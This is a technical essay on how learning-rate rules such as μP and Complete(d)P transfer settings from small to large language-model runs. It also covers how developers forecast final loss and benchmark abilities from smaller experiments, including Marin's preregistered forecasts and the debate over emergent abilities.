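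There is less evidence that the range narrows, but it is fairly direct. Wortsman and colleagues found that, without QK-Norm, larger models began to diverge at lower learning rates. QK-Norm greatly reduced sensitivity, but sensitivity still increased with model size, and did so faster when they added layers than when they widened them. They also tried μP, which is designed to keep the best rate steady as a network widens. It did so but did not reduce sensitivity, so a shift in the best rate cannot be the main cause.

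The range can also narrow as training gets longer. Chen and colleagues found a learning rate that was safe for 4 billion tokens but not for 16 billion. Wortsman and colleagues saw no meaningful change in sensitivity when they halved or doubled the number of steps, but they used z-loss and some weight decay, both of which delay or prevent that kind of failure.

All these tests covered a thousandfold range of learning rates, which is much wider than a developer needs if they can get within a factor of two of the best rate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a smaller error would raise the loss of a 707-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*. A rate roughly half the best one raised the loss by only 0.0066, slightly less than the standard deviation between seeds that Kim and colleagues measured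 in a smaller model. But loss falls so slowly late in training that making up the difference would have taken 17 percent more compute.

### Why width moves the best rate

A parameterization is a set of rules for how the initial weights and learning rates depend on a network's size. The standard parameterization uses smaller initial weights in wider layers so that signals start at a reasonable size. It uses the same learning rate for every layer.

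*Tensor Programs V* shows what goes wrong with a network that has one number as input, n hidden neurons and one number as output. Its output is (v·u)x, where u lists the input weights and v the output weights. Each weight in u starts at a size of about 1, and each weight in v at about 1/√n. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds θu to v and θv to u, where θ depends on the example and the error. The output becomes

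$$\big(v\cdot u+\theta\,u\cdot u+\theta\,v\cdot v+\theta^2\,u\cdot v\big)\,x$$

The term u·u is a sum of n squares that are each about 1, so it is about n, while v·v is about 1. The same step therefore changes the output by about 256θx in a network with 256 neurons and by about 8,192θx in one with 8,192. Dividing the learning rate by n would stop this growth, but it would also shrink the v·v term, which comes from the change in the input weights, to about θ/n. The input layer of a wide network would then hardly learn, so no single learning rate suits both layers at every width.

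The Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP, scales the learning rate and initial weights differently for different layers. In this example, it multiplies the input layer's learning rate by n, divides the output layer's by n, and starts each output weight at about 1/n. The two terms become θ(u·u)/n and θn(v·v), which are both about θ at any width.

The rules for Adam are different. The learning rates for the hidden and output layers are inversely proportional to width, while the rate for the embeddings, the weights that turn tokens into vectors, stays the same. So most of a wider network still trains at a lower rate under μP. The developer tunes a base rate that stays constant as width changes, and the rules convert it into a rate for each layer.

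### How well μP works

*Tensor Programs V* reports that, under the standard parameterization, copying settings from a small model to a larger one made training diverge for both a translation model and BERT. Under μP, models trained with the copied settings at least matched the published results. The largest test transferred settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model to a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the large run, and the large model performed comparably to a GPT-3 model twice its size.

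That comparison was imperfect because the μP model used a different form of attention from the original GPT-3, and the team mistakenly reran its baseline with the original form. Even with good learning-rate transfer, the μP model diverged so often in 16-bit arithmetic that the team switched to 32-bit.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) supports part of the method by proving that, for a simple class of multilayer networks, the best base learning rate approaches a fixed positive value as width grows. Real transformers have many more parts, and some of them interfere with transfer. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) found that transfer mostly worked from 2 million to 10 billion parameters, but failed with the usual attention scaling, with standard weight decay, or with adjustable scaling factors in the normalization layers. The same scaling factors eliminated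 brief loss spikes in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so a component that makes training more stable can also make the best learning rate harder to transfer.

Researchers also disagree about why μP helps. For models trained with AdamW (the usual version of Adam with weight decay), *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* attributes nearly all of μP's advantage to the embedding layer's learning rate. Under the standard parameterization, this rate is too low in wide models, which makes training unstable. Raising it in proportion to width, without the rest of μP, made training much smoother and improved hyperparameter transfer.

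The standard parameterization also works better than infinite-width theory implies. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) found that the best learning rates under this parameterization fall much more slowly with width than the theory predicts. With the loss function used to train language models, training can remain stable at rates where the theory predicts instability.

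### Depth, batch size and training length

The theory behind μP covers width. *Tensor Programs V* also reported transfer across depth, batch size and training time, but only in experiments, and the best scale for the initial weights did not transfer well to deeper networks. Later work has found that the best learning rate also changes with batch size and training time.

Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, combined rules for all of these into one recipe, Complete(d)P. For depth, it reduces how much each layer adds to the signal passing through the network. If the number of layers grows by a factor m_L, it multiplies each layer's contribution by m_L to the power −α, where α is between 1/2 and 1. If the batch grows by a factor m_B and the number of training tokens by m_D, the learning rate becomes

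$$\eta=\eta_{\text{base}}\sqrt{\frac{m_B}{m_D}}$$

in addition to the adjustments for width and depth. Quadrupling the batch doubles the rate, because averaging over more text makes the gradient less noisy. Quadrupling the training length at the same batch size halves it.

Researchers tuned a 50-million-parameter model on 1.6 billion tokens, then converted the settings for a run with about 600 times the compute and used them without further tuning. Using separately tuned settings for 13 types of components gave a 2.3-fold speedup at the small scale but only a 1.32-fold speedup at the large one. They do not know whether the transfer was imperfect or the benefit itself fades with scale. They tested only one type of model, one dataset and one shape of learning-rate schedule.

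The correction for training length is the least settled part. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' best rates fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of tokens, an exponent of 0.5. But several other experiments support a smaller one:

- *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024) fitted power laws to the best rates at 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens and used them to predict the best rate for longer runs. Its exponent for large models was 0.32.
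- *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found 0.32 again with a different optimizer, in a 208-million-parameter model trained on 10 to 166 billion tokens. Predictions for training lengths left out of the fit were off by 1.5 percent on average.
- *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found that 0.5 was too large and used 1/3.

Marin's Delphi models show how much the exponent matters. Delphi is a series of language models that Marin used to forecast the loss of its largest member, which has 25 billion parameters. According to Marin, the recipe follows Complete(d)P but multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. The largest model trained on 628 billion tokens, so the correction is

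$$\left(\frac{2.5}{628}\right)^{0.3}\approx 0.19$$

This cuts the base rate of 0.0063 for the main weight matrices to about 0.0012, before any other adjustment. An exponent of 0.5 would give a factor of 0.063 and a rate only a third as high. The choice of exponent matters less for a shorter run. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a model with the same constants and about 7 billion training tokens, for which the factor is 0.73 with an exponent of 0.3 and 0.60 with 0.5. The difference grows as the large run gets further in scale from the small one, and developers most need the rule when that gap is wide.

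A larger batch can offset the correction to the learning rate. Delphi's largest model used about 8.4 million tokens per step. If its base batch of 64 means 64 sequences of the same length, the batch grew 32-fold, and the square-root rule would raise the rate by a factor of 5.7, almost canceling the correction. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) gives batch growth as a possible reason why some studies find that the best rate rises with the number of tokens.

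The best peak rate also depends on the schedule. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, found that it falls much more steeply with training length when the rate stays constant than when it declines steadily to zero. A constant rate has to be high enough to make progress early on and low enough to average out noise at the end, and the noise matters more in a long run. A declining rate can meet both needs because it starts high and ends low. They argue that earlier tests of μP overlooked this, so differences in schedule may explain some of the disagreement about exponents.

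### Weight decay and other settings that move together

Common software applies weight decay by multiplying the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting. Any rule that lowers the learning rate therefore also weakens the decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that μP's learning rates transferred well to a 1-billion-parameter model only with "independent" weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − λ regardless of the learning rate.

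Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, treat these settings as a unit. They define a timescale

$$\tau=\frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

where B is the batch size and D the number of training tokens. It is roughly the fraction of the run whose updates still influence the weights. The best value falls as the number of tokens per parameter rises, with an exponent of about −0.52 according to *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026).

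The K2 team adopted nearly the same rule, with τ falling as one over the square root of tokens per parameter. Its 3.7B, 7B and 32B models all trained on 22 trillion tokens with a weight decay of 0.06. At the learning rates in the table, τ is about 4 percent of the run for the 3.7B model and 10 percent for the 32B model. The learning rate falls as one over the square root of model size, so τ rises as the square root of model size. The rule requires the same increase when the data stay fixed, so one weight decay could serve all three models.

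*Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports that rescaled loss curves from models with 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters nearly coincide when τ, tokens per parameter and the schedule are suitably matched. The K2 team reports nearly identical rescaled curves for four of its models, including the 7B model, even though that model's training was rolled back many times.

Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, tested how the best settings change when a small model trains for up to 256 times the standard compute-optimal length. The square-root pattern for weight decay held, but the best learning rate schedule changed. A linear decline was best at the standard length, and a cosine-shaped one was better at 8 and 32 times that length. The best β₂ for AdamW, which sets how slowly its average of squared gradients changes, rose from 0.95 at the standard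 length to about 0.9992 at 128 times it, and slower averages needed lower learning rates.

That may conflict with stability, because Bai and colleagues found that a β₂ close to 1 made loss spikes more frequent. Everett and Qiu also expect very slow averages to become unstable at some point. Their models had at most 253 million parameters, so their tests don't show where that point lies for large models.

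Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared 4,842 learning-rate schedules at five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer run, so someone who tunes on short runs cannot get the best longer schedule by extending the best short one.

### Intrinsic or a matter of design

Much of large models' apparent sensitivity to the learning rate comes from poor design. Copying a small model's learning rate to a large one can ruin the run under the standard parameterization but usually works under μP. QK-Norm and z-loss make many more learning rates usable, and correcting the learning rate of a single layer can remove much of the instability. The size of these improvements suggests that large networks are not inherently untrainable outside a tiny range of settings.

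Sensitivity to the learning rate still rose with size in models that had QK-Norm, and μP did not reduce it. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues varied the learning rates of separate components, they found sharp cliffs where training diverged. The boundary had a complicated shape even at a coarse scale, in addition to the fine fractal detail that Sohl-Dickstein had found in tiny networks. Simple statistical models predicted the boundary poorly, but a search that stayed close to settings already known to work did well.

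Extrapolating the learning rate can also go wrong when training doesn't diverge. Yang and colleagues trained models with 22 to 707 million parameters and found that at larger scales the best learning rate stops following a power law and is higher than the value extrapolated from small runs. The 17 percent compute penalty came from using runs of 5 and 8 billion tokens to predict the best rate for 100 billion.

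They traced the problem to the size of the weights. In many layers, normalization cancels the weights' overall size, so the effect of each step depends on how far it turns their direction. At low learning rates, the weights take longer to settle at a stable size, and until they do, the same learning rate turns them by varying amounts. When they extrapolated the amount of turning instead of the learning rate, the penalty fell to about 1 percent. Delphi's optimizer avoids the problem by holding the main weight matrices at a fixed size, which also makes weight decay unnecessary for them.

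Yang and colleagues' most accurate method used short runs of the full-size model and tried ten learning rates at each length. At 13 percent of a full run per rate, the sweep would use 1.3 times the compute of the run it was meant to prepare. Extrapolating from smaller models gave a penalty of about 2 percent, but that sweep used even more compute because the smaller models trained on all 100 billion tokens. A frontier developer would have to extrapolate from much smaller experiments, and none of these tests measured the error of extrapolating that far.

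*Tensor Programs V* points out that it is strange that this kind of transfer works. Tuning a small model is useful only if its best learning rate is already close to the large model's, but the large model is worth training only if it learns something the small one did not. The best learning rate must therefore settle at a modest width, while the function the network computes keeps changing as width grows. The paper calls the best learning rate a "macroscopic" or "coarse" variable and the function a "microscopic" one, and leaves open why the learning rate settles so much sooner.

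## Forecasting the final loss from smaller runs

Good rules for choosing the learning rate also make the final loss easier to forecast. If every run in a series uses nearly the best settings for its size, the final losses tend to lie on a smooth curve, and a forecaster can extend that curve to a much larger run. The Marin project has tested this by publishing forecasts before it knew the results.

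### A formula for the loss

The usual curve is a power law plus a constant:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here C is the training compute in FLOP and L is the final loss. The term AC^(−α) is the part of the loss that more compute can remove, and α sets how quickly it shrinks. E is the level the loss would approach with unlimited compute, and it is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, after "My sister's name is", even a perfect model could only assign probabilities to possible next words.

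The formula has three unknowns, so three runs are enough to solve for them. Suppose three runs of the same recipe give these losses (the numbers are invented):

| Compute (FLOP) | Final loss |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.400 |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.920 |
| 3 × 10²⁰ | 2.584 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.480 and the next by 0.336, which is 0.7 times as much. So 10^(−α) is 0.7, and α is about 0.155. If each further tenfold increase gains 0.7 times as much as the one before, all the future gains add up to 0.336 × 0.7/0.3 = 0.784. E is therefore 2.584 − 0.784 = 1.800. A run of 10²³ FLOP has 333 times the compute of the largest run in the table, so the forecast is

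$$1.800 + 0.784 \times 333^{-0.155} \approx 2.119$$

In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng (2026) describes scaling laws as straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. If E is above zero, only the removable part of the loss, L − E, follows a straight line. Extending a straight line through the last two losses in the table would give a forecast of 1.90, because the loss on that line falls toward zero instead of 1.8.

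Small errors also grow when a forecaster extrapolates this far. Suppose the largest of the three runs was unlucky and finished at 2.592. The extra 0.008 is about one standard deviation between seeds in Kim and colleagues' 300-million-parameter model. The same calculation now gives an α of 0.165, an E of 1.884 and a forecast of 2.155. The error has grown from 0.008 to 0.036, or 1.7 percent of the loss. Forecasters therefore fit the curve to many runs, so that the errors partly cancel. In this example E changed by more than twice as much as the forecast, because the errors in E and α partly offset each other, so a forecast can be accurate even if the fitted constants are not.

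### Kaplan, Chinchilla and GPT-4

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models follows power laws in model size, data and compute. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

$$L(N,D) = E + A\,N^{-a} + B\,D^{-b}$$

The two teams disagreed about how to use additional compute. Kaplan's team recommended putting most of it into a larger model, while Hoffmann's recommended increasing parameters and tokens at about the same rate. Hoffmann's team then trained a model called Chinchilla this way, and it outperformed a model four times its size that had used similar compute. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate schedule, which Kaplan's team had not matched to the length of each run. Extrapolating from a smooth curve can therefore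 lead to a poor choice of model size if the small runs behind it used poor settings.

Weng lists three methods for finding the best split between parameters and tokens. One varies the number of tokens for models of fixed size, and another fits the formula for L(N, D) directly. The third, called IsoFLOP, fixes a compute budget and divides it differently in each run. With 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, for example, a developer can train a 6.7-billion-parameter model on about 7 billion tokens, as Marin did, or a 1.4-billion-parameter model on about 35 billion. The loss is lowest at some intermediate size, because a model that is too large trains on too little text and one that is too small cannot learn enough from it. The forecaster repeats this at several budgets and fits the curve to the lowest loss at each.

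OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law plus a constant to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The company reported in 2023 that the forecast was very accurate. But it published the forecast only after the run, and left out the compute figures that outsiders would need to check it.

### Marin's advance forecasts

Marin's Delphi models, trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, provide a better test. Marin reports that the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, was within 0.2 percent of a forecast the team had registered in advance.

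Marin says that the forecast took 300 times less compute than the run itself. The title of the project's account, *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*, suggests that the figure compares the final run with only the largest run in the fit. The small runs together took more compute than that. For instance, six runs at each of five budgets between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP would take about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 2.7 percent of the final run's compute. The forecast would then take nearly 40 times less compute than the final run.

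Marin then switched to mixture-of-experts models. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active per token, and that the final loss was lower. Hall reports that it was within 1 percent of the forecast, so it must have been between about 2.229 and 2.252. Dial reports that a later model called Snowball, with 67 billion parameters, also finished within 1 percent of its target. Neither run had a loss spike.

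| Run | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi 25B | 25 billion | 0.6 trillion | 1 × 10²³ | Within 0.2 percent |
| 129B | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 1 × 10²³ | Lower, within 1 percent |
| Snowball 67B | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | Within 1 percent |
| 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | In line with it after a few weeks |

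The Marin team forecast the 535B model's result on Paloma, a standard collection of texts for measuring loss. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that the team based this forecast on runs 300 times smaller. Even a run of that size takes about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 11 times as much as training Pythia-410M.

This run is a weaker test of the original forecast because the team planned to improve the model during training. Open Athena therefore called the forecast a lower bound on performance. Dial lists an update to the data mix, a second data phase and two increases in the length of text the model processes at once. If such a run ends with a lower loss than forecast, the changes may be the reason, and they may also hide an error in the forecast.

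### What made the runs predictable

Hall says that the team had simply guessed the hyperparameters for its troubled 32B run. Before the 535B run, the team trained as much as it could on the new chips for about a month and looked through graphs by hand for problems that nobody had thought of. Dial describes several that they found:

- In about one run in ten, the measured size of the output layer's weights collapsed roughly once every 10,000 steps, because of a faulty calculation spread over several chips.
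- In a small model, the largest gradient spike was about 6 times the median gradient. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate by 20 percent increased this to about 60 times, and raising it by 40 percent increased it to about 700 times.
- Without z-loss, the loss blew up when models trained for much longer than the compute-optimal length.

A loss forecast assumes that the large run will have no problems that the small runs didn't have, and engineers have to do a lot of work to make that true.

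They also have to keep the settings close to the best ones as the runs grow. For the 535B recipe, Marin fitted a formula for the learning rate of the parts that use Adam:

$$\eta = 0.0876\; D^{-0.346}\; h^{-0.345}\,\sqrt{B}$$

Here D is the number of training tokens, h is the width of the network and B is the number of tokens per batch. With 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and batches of 46.1 million tokens, the formula gives about 0.00076. If the formula were badly wrong at large scale, the large run's final loss would be above the curve even if the small runs fitted the curve perfectly.

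### How accurate 0.2 percent is

An error of 0.2 percent is larger than it sounds, because loss changes very slowly with compute. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI coding company Magic reports that increasing the compute for its own models about tenfold, from roughly 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, lowered the loss by 4 percent on code, 6 percent on research papers and 9 percent on mathematical reasoning. These losses are measured in bits per byte of text, which allows comparisons between models that divide text into tokens differently.

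At those rates, lowering the loss by 1 percent takes 27 to 77 percent more compute, depending on the text, and lowering it by 0.2 percent (0.0045 on a loss of 2.25) takes 5 to 12 percent more. A new method that saved 10 percent of the compute would be valuable, but its effect on the loss would be about as large as the error in Marin's best forecast. A developer who tried the method in one large run and compared the result with the forecast could not tell whether it had worked.

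Larger gains are easier to distinguish from forecast error. Hall says the 129B model's recipe was theoretically 6.7 times as efficient as the Delphi recipe. On the curve in the worked example, 6.7 times as much compute lowers the loss at 10²³ FLOP by about 0.08, or 4 percent, which is well above the forecast errors in the table.

Delphi's error of only 0.2 percent may also have been partly luck. If the errors of such forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.5 percent, about 31 percent of forecasts would be off by 0.2 percent or less. The three completed forecasts together are stronger evidence. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2 percent would produce three results at least this good only about 1 percent of the time, and a standard deviation of 1 percent would do so about 7 percent of the time. So the typical error is probably below 1 percent,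 at least for this team and recipes like these.

Error bars that forecasters calculate from the fit itself are less trustworthy. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi point out that the usual confidence intervals assume normally distributed errors and a correct formula, and that both assumptions systematically fail in extrapolation. In a simulation based on data like Pythia's, the standard intervals contained the true loss less often than they should have.

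Testing the curve on runs of intermediate size is safer. Marin left its best models at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP out of the fit, as well as the one at 10²³, and trained them with several seeds. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a page about a later stage of training, lets readers remove the largest of the small runs from a fit. The predictions for 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP then get worse, and if readers remove more, the fit collapses. How far a forecast can reach therefore depends on the range of sizes among the small runs as well as their number.

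### One curve for each recipe

A scaling law describes one training recipe. By its own measurements, Magic matched the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 on code with a 48th of the compute, so DeepSeek's scaling curve would not have predicted the loss of Magic's model. The advantage also depended on the text, and was 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. Over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the advantage was 47-fold on code and 15-fold on mathematical reasoning. Magic chose the test texts, and other texts might give different ratios.

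Someone choosing between two recipes needs to fit a curve for each, because the better recipe at small scale may be worse at large scale. Suppose a second recipe has the same E as the one in the worked example and a loss 0.010 lower at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but an α of 0.145 instead of 0.155. Its loss is also lower in both of the smaller runs, but the curves cross at about 10²¹ FLOP, and at 10²³ its loss is 0.015 higher. Fitting both curves could reveal the crossing, but only if the fits were accurate enough to detect a difference of 0.015, which is 0.7 percent of the loss.

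The formula for these curves is also wrong under some conditions. Hoffmann's version implies that a larger model always does better on the same data, but a model much too large for its data can memorize the training text and do worse on new text. It also implies that a model with no training data has an infinite loss, but an untrained model's loss is finite. Forecasters therefore have to stay within the conditions the formula describes, such as a single pass over plentiful data.

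Published forecasts may also make training look more predictable than it is. Registering a forecast in advance stops a team from adjusting it afterwards, but the team still chooses which runs to forecast. Dial says that Marin wanted an architecture it was confident would scale predictably, and that a very different design would have needed larger benefits to justify losing the evidence from earlier runs. That was sensible for a project with one large run and a deadline. Marin's record is therefore good evidence that researchers can build predictable recipes, but weak evidence about recipes that weren't designed to be predictable. Companies that don't publish their forecasts in advance can also choose to publish only the successful ones.

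### Forecasts from the whole loss curve

A run produces a loss at every step, and forecasters can use the whole curve as well as its end. Hoffmann's formula suggests why the rescaled curves of models of different sizes can nearly coincide, as they did for the K2 team. Under that formula, the best division of a fixed budget between parameters and tokens satisfies

$$a\,A\,N^{-a} = b\,B\,D^{-b}$$

so the part of the loss due to limited model size and the part due to limited data are always in the same proportion, b to a. Now suppose a run has completed a fraction s of its training, and treat the loss at that point as the loss of a run on sD tokens. Dividing the removable loss at that point by its final value gives

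$$\frac{L_s - E}{L_{\text{final}} - E} = \frac{b + a\,s^{-b}}{a+b}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the number of parameters or the number of tokens. With the exponents that Hoffmann's team estimated, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the removable loss halfway through training is 12 percent above its final value, whatever the model's size.

Real curves have a different shape, because the learning rate is usually still high halfway through a run, which keeps the loss higher than the formula implies. But if all the runs use the same shape of schedule, this can affect them in the same way. In 2025, Shikai Qiu and colleagues found that the rescaled curves of compute-optimal models collapse onto one curve. When the learning rate fell during training, the curves differed less between model sizes than between seeds.

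Developers can use the shared curve to check a large run early, because a run that departs from it probably has a problem. They can also use it to forecast the final loss, and the forecast improves as the run proceeds. If the removable loss is 0.400 halfway through and the shared curve is at 1.12 there, the final removable loss should be about 0.357. Developers can then stop a disappointing run and save the remaining compute, but they have already used half of the run to make this forecast.

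Another approach is to fit a statistical model of how the settings of many runs affect the loss. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* does this using the compute, data mix, learning rate and fraction of the run completed. It fits the early part of the loss curves and predicts the final loss. One version fits all compute scales together, and another fits each scale separately. Combining the scales provides more data, but it helps only if the settings have similar effects at each scale or if the model can learn how the effects change.

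A predictor of this kind could replace some experiments, such as testing an untried combination of learning rate and data mix. But it can learn the effect of a setting only if that setting varied in its data. If every run used the same optimizer, the predictor has no basis for estimating what a new one would do. This limits its usefulness, since researchers most want to test new ideas.

### Why the average is predictable when the weights are not

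Researchers can forecast a run's final loss to within 1 percent, even though two runs that differ by a single bit can end with very different weights. This is possible partly because the loss is an average over very many tokens. Suppose two models' losses on a token typically differ by 0.5, with either model equally likely to do better, and the differences are independent from token to token. Over a million tokens, their average losses would then differ by only about 0.0005. The measured spread between seeds is larger, around 0.008 in Kim and colleagues' model, so the differences cannot be fully independent, and some runs are slightly better across tokens in general.

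This explains why runs of the same recipe agree with each other, but it does not explain why the loss falls along a smooth curve as the runs get larger. Eric Michaud and colleagues have proposed that a model learns a very large number of separate patterns, starting with the most common. Suppose the kth most common pattern matters in proportion to k^(−1.5), and a model learns the first n. The loss from all the patterns it has missed is then roughly proportional to

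$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-1.5} \approx 2\,n^{-0.5}$$

which is a power law, although the model learns each pattern all at once. Doubling n removes 29 percent of this loss. But if chance leads a model to learn the 1,001st pattern instead of the 1,000th, the loss changes by less than one part in a million. The total is predictable because no single rare pattern matters much to it.

This picture is simplified, and nobody has shown that language models learn this way. It also doesn't guarantee that the curve will continue. But if it is roughly right, a forecaster can know quite precisely how much loss the unlearned patterns add in total and still have little idea whether a particular run has learned the 1,000th pattern.

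## Forecasting abilities and behavior

Developers forecast the final loss mainly because a lower loss usually goes with a more capable model. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so two models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in a single ability. Suppose mathematical reasoning makes up 1 percent of the test tokens, and one model's loss on those tokens is 0.5 while another's is 1.5. The first model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 61 percent, and the second about 22 percent. This difference changes the average loss by only 0.01, which the second model can offset by being slightly better on everything else.

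The text used to measure loss can also change which models score higher on a task at a given loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage. The RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on C4 text, but the C4 models scored higher at a given loss on program code.

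Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes, hyperparameters or architectures differ. Allen-Zhu warns that some architectures reach a low loss early but reason poorly, which suggests that there are exceptions. Even if models with the same loss always had the same abilities, a forecaster could not tell from this which abilities go with a loss that no model has reached yet.

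### From compute to a score in two steps

Many forecasters therefore predict accuracy in two steps. They first forecast a "soft" metric that changes smoothly with compute, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Then they convert that forecast into accuracy with a curve fitted to models whose accuracy they already know.

Marin used this method to forecast the Delphi models' scores on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The soft metric was the log-probability of each choice for MMLU, and bits per byte for the other two. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, accuracy stays near chance even while the soft metric improves, so the small Delphi models cannot show how one converts into the other. Marin fitted that curve, a sigmoid, to models from outside the series:

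$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(s_0-s)}}$$

Here s is the soft metric (lower is better), s₀ is its value at 50 percent accuracy, and k sets how steep the curve is. Meta had used a similar method for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's scaling runs used at most 10²² FLOP, and the planned model needed 3,800 times as much.

The second step can magnify errors from the first. Suppose accuracy rises from 10 to 90 percent as s falls by 0.2. Then k is about 22, and an error of 0.01 in s shifts a 50 percent forecast by about 5.5 percentage points. The conversion curve may also be wrong for the new model, because the models used to fit it learned from different data.

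### Fitting accuracy directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the soft metric. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a power law to accuracy itself:

$$-\ln Q = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Q is the accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. Suppose Q is 10 percent at 10²¹ FLOP and 30 percent at 10²² FLOP. Then the tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.52, from 2.30 to 1.20. If the next tenfold increase does the same, Q reaches 53 percent at 10²³ FLOP. For smaller amounts of compute, the formula gives 1.2 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP and 0.02 percent at 10¹⁹. A single smooth formula produces all of these scores, but someone who saw only the scores might think the ability had appeared suddenly.

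Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2 points across twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. When they compared methods, the direct fit had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method averaged 4.4 and 4.7.

The extrapolations were fairly short, and the fit used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. The curves were also fitted to models trained on a single data mix. Models trained on C4 alone stayed at chance on mathematics and programming, so their scores gave no trend to extend. The direct method is therefore a good choice when a developer already has models that can do part of the task, but developers often lack such models for the abilities they most want to anticipate.

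### The dispute over sudden jumps

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models seem to lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many such jumps come from how performance is measured. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the score goes from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 percent, so the early improvement barely shows.

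That explains a jump but doesn't make it easy to forecast, because users still need the whole answer to be right. Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, because the outcome also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) investigated this using scores on individual questions from many model families. If the probability of the right option rises from 30 to 35 percent but that of a wrong one rises from 25 to 40, the soft metric improves but the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

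Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment and found that scores on only 18 of them (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, were very noisy or showed no trend. The same task could also behave differently in different experiments. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a smooth curve in one set of models and an irregular one in another, possibly because the two versions of the test differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

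The 39 percent probably underestimates how many tasks are predictable. A task counted as regular only if it followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task with a clean sigmoid could count as irregular. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto combined results from about 100 public models and found that several seemingly emergent abilities follow a smooth sigmoid. But a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate while it is still near its floor, so a task that is regular in hindsight can still be hard to forecast.

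Some of the same researchers at New York University later found a better method. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 144 public training runs, each scored on 66 tasks, to forecast the rest of a run from its first 20 percent. Its inputs are the benchmark scores so far and the model's probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens, rather than their average. On other runs, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid fitted to the loss, even though the sigmoid was given the true future loss. When comparing two models, it correctly predicted which would eventually perform better 76.6 percent of the time.

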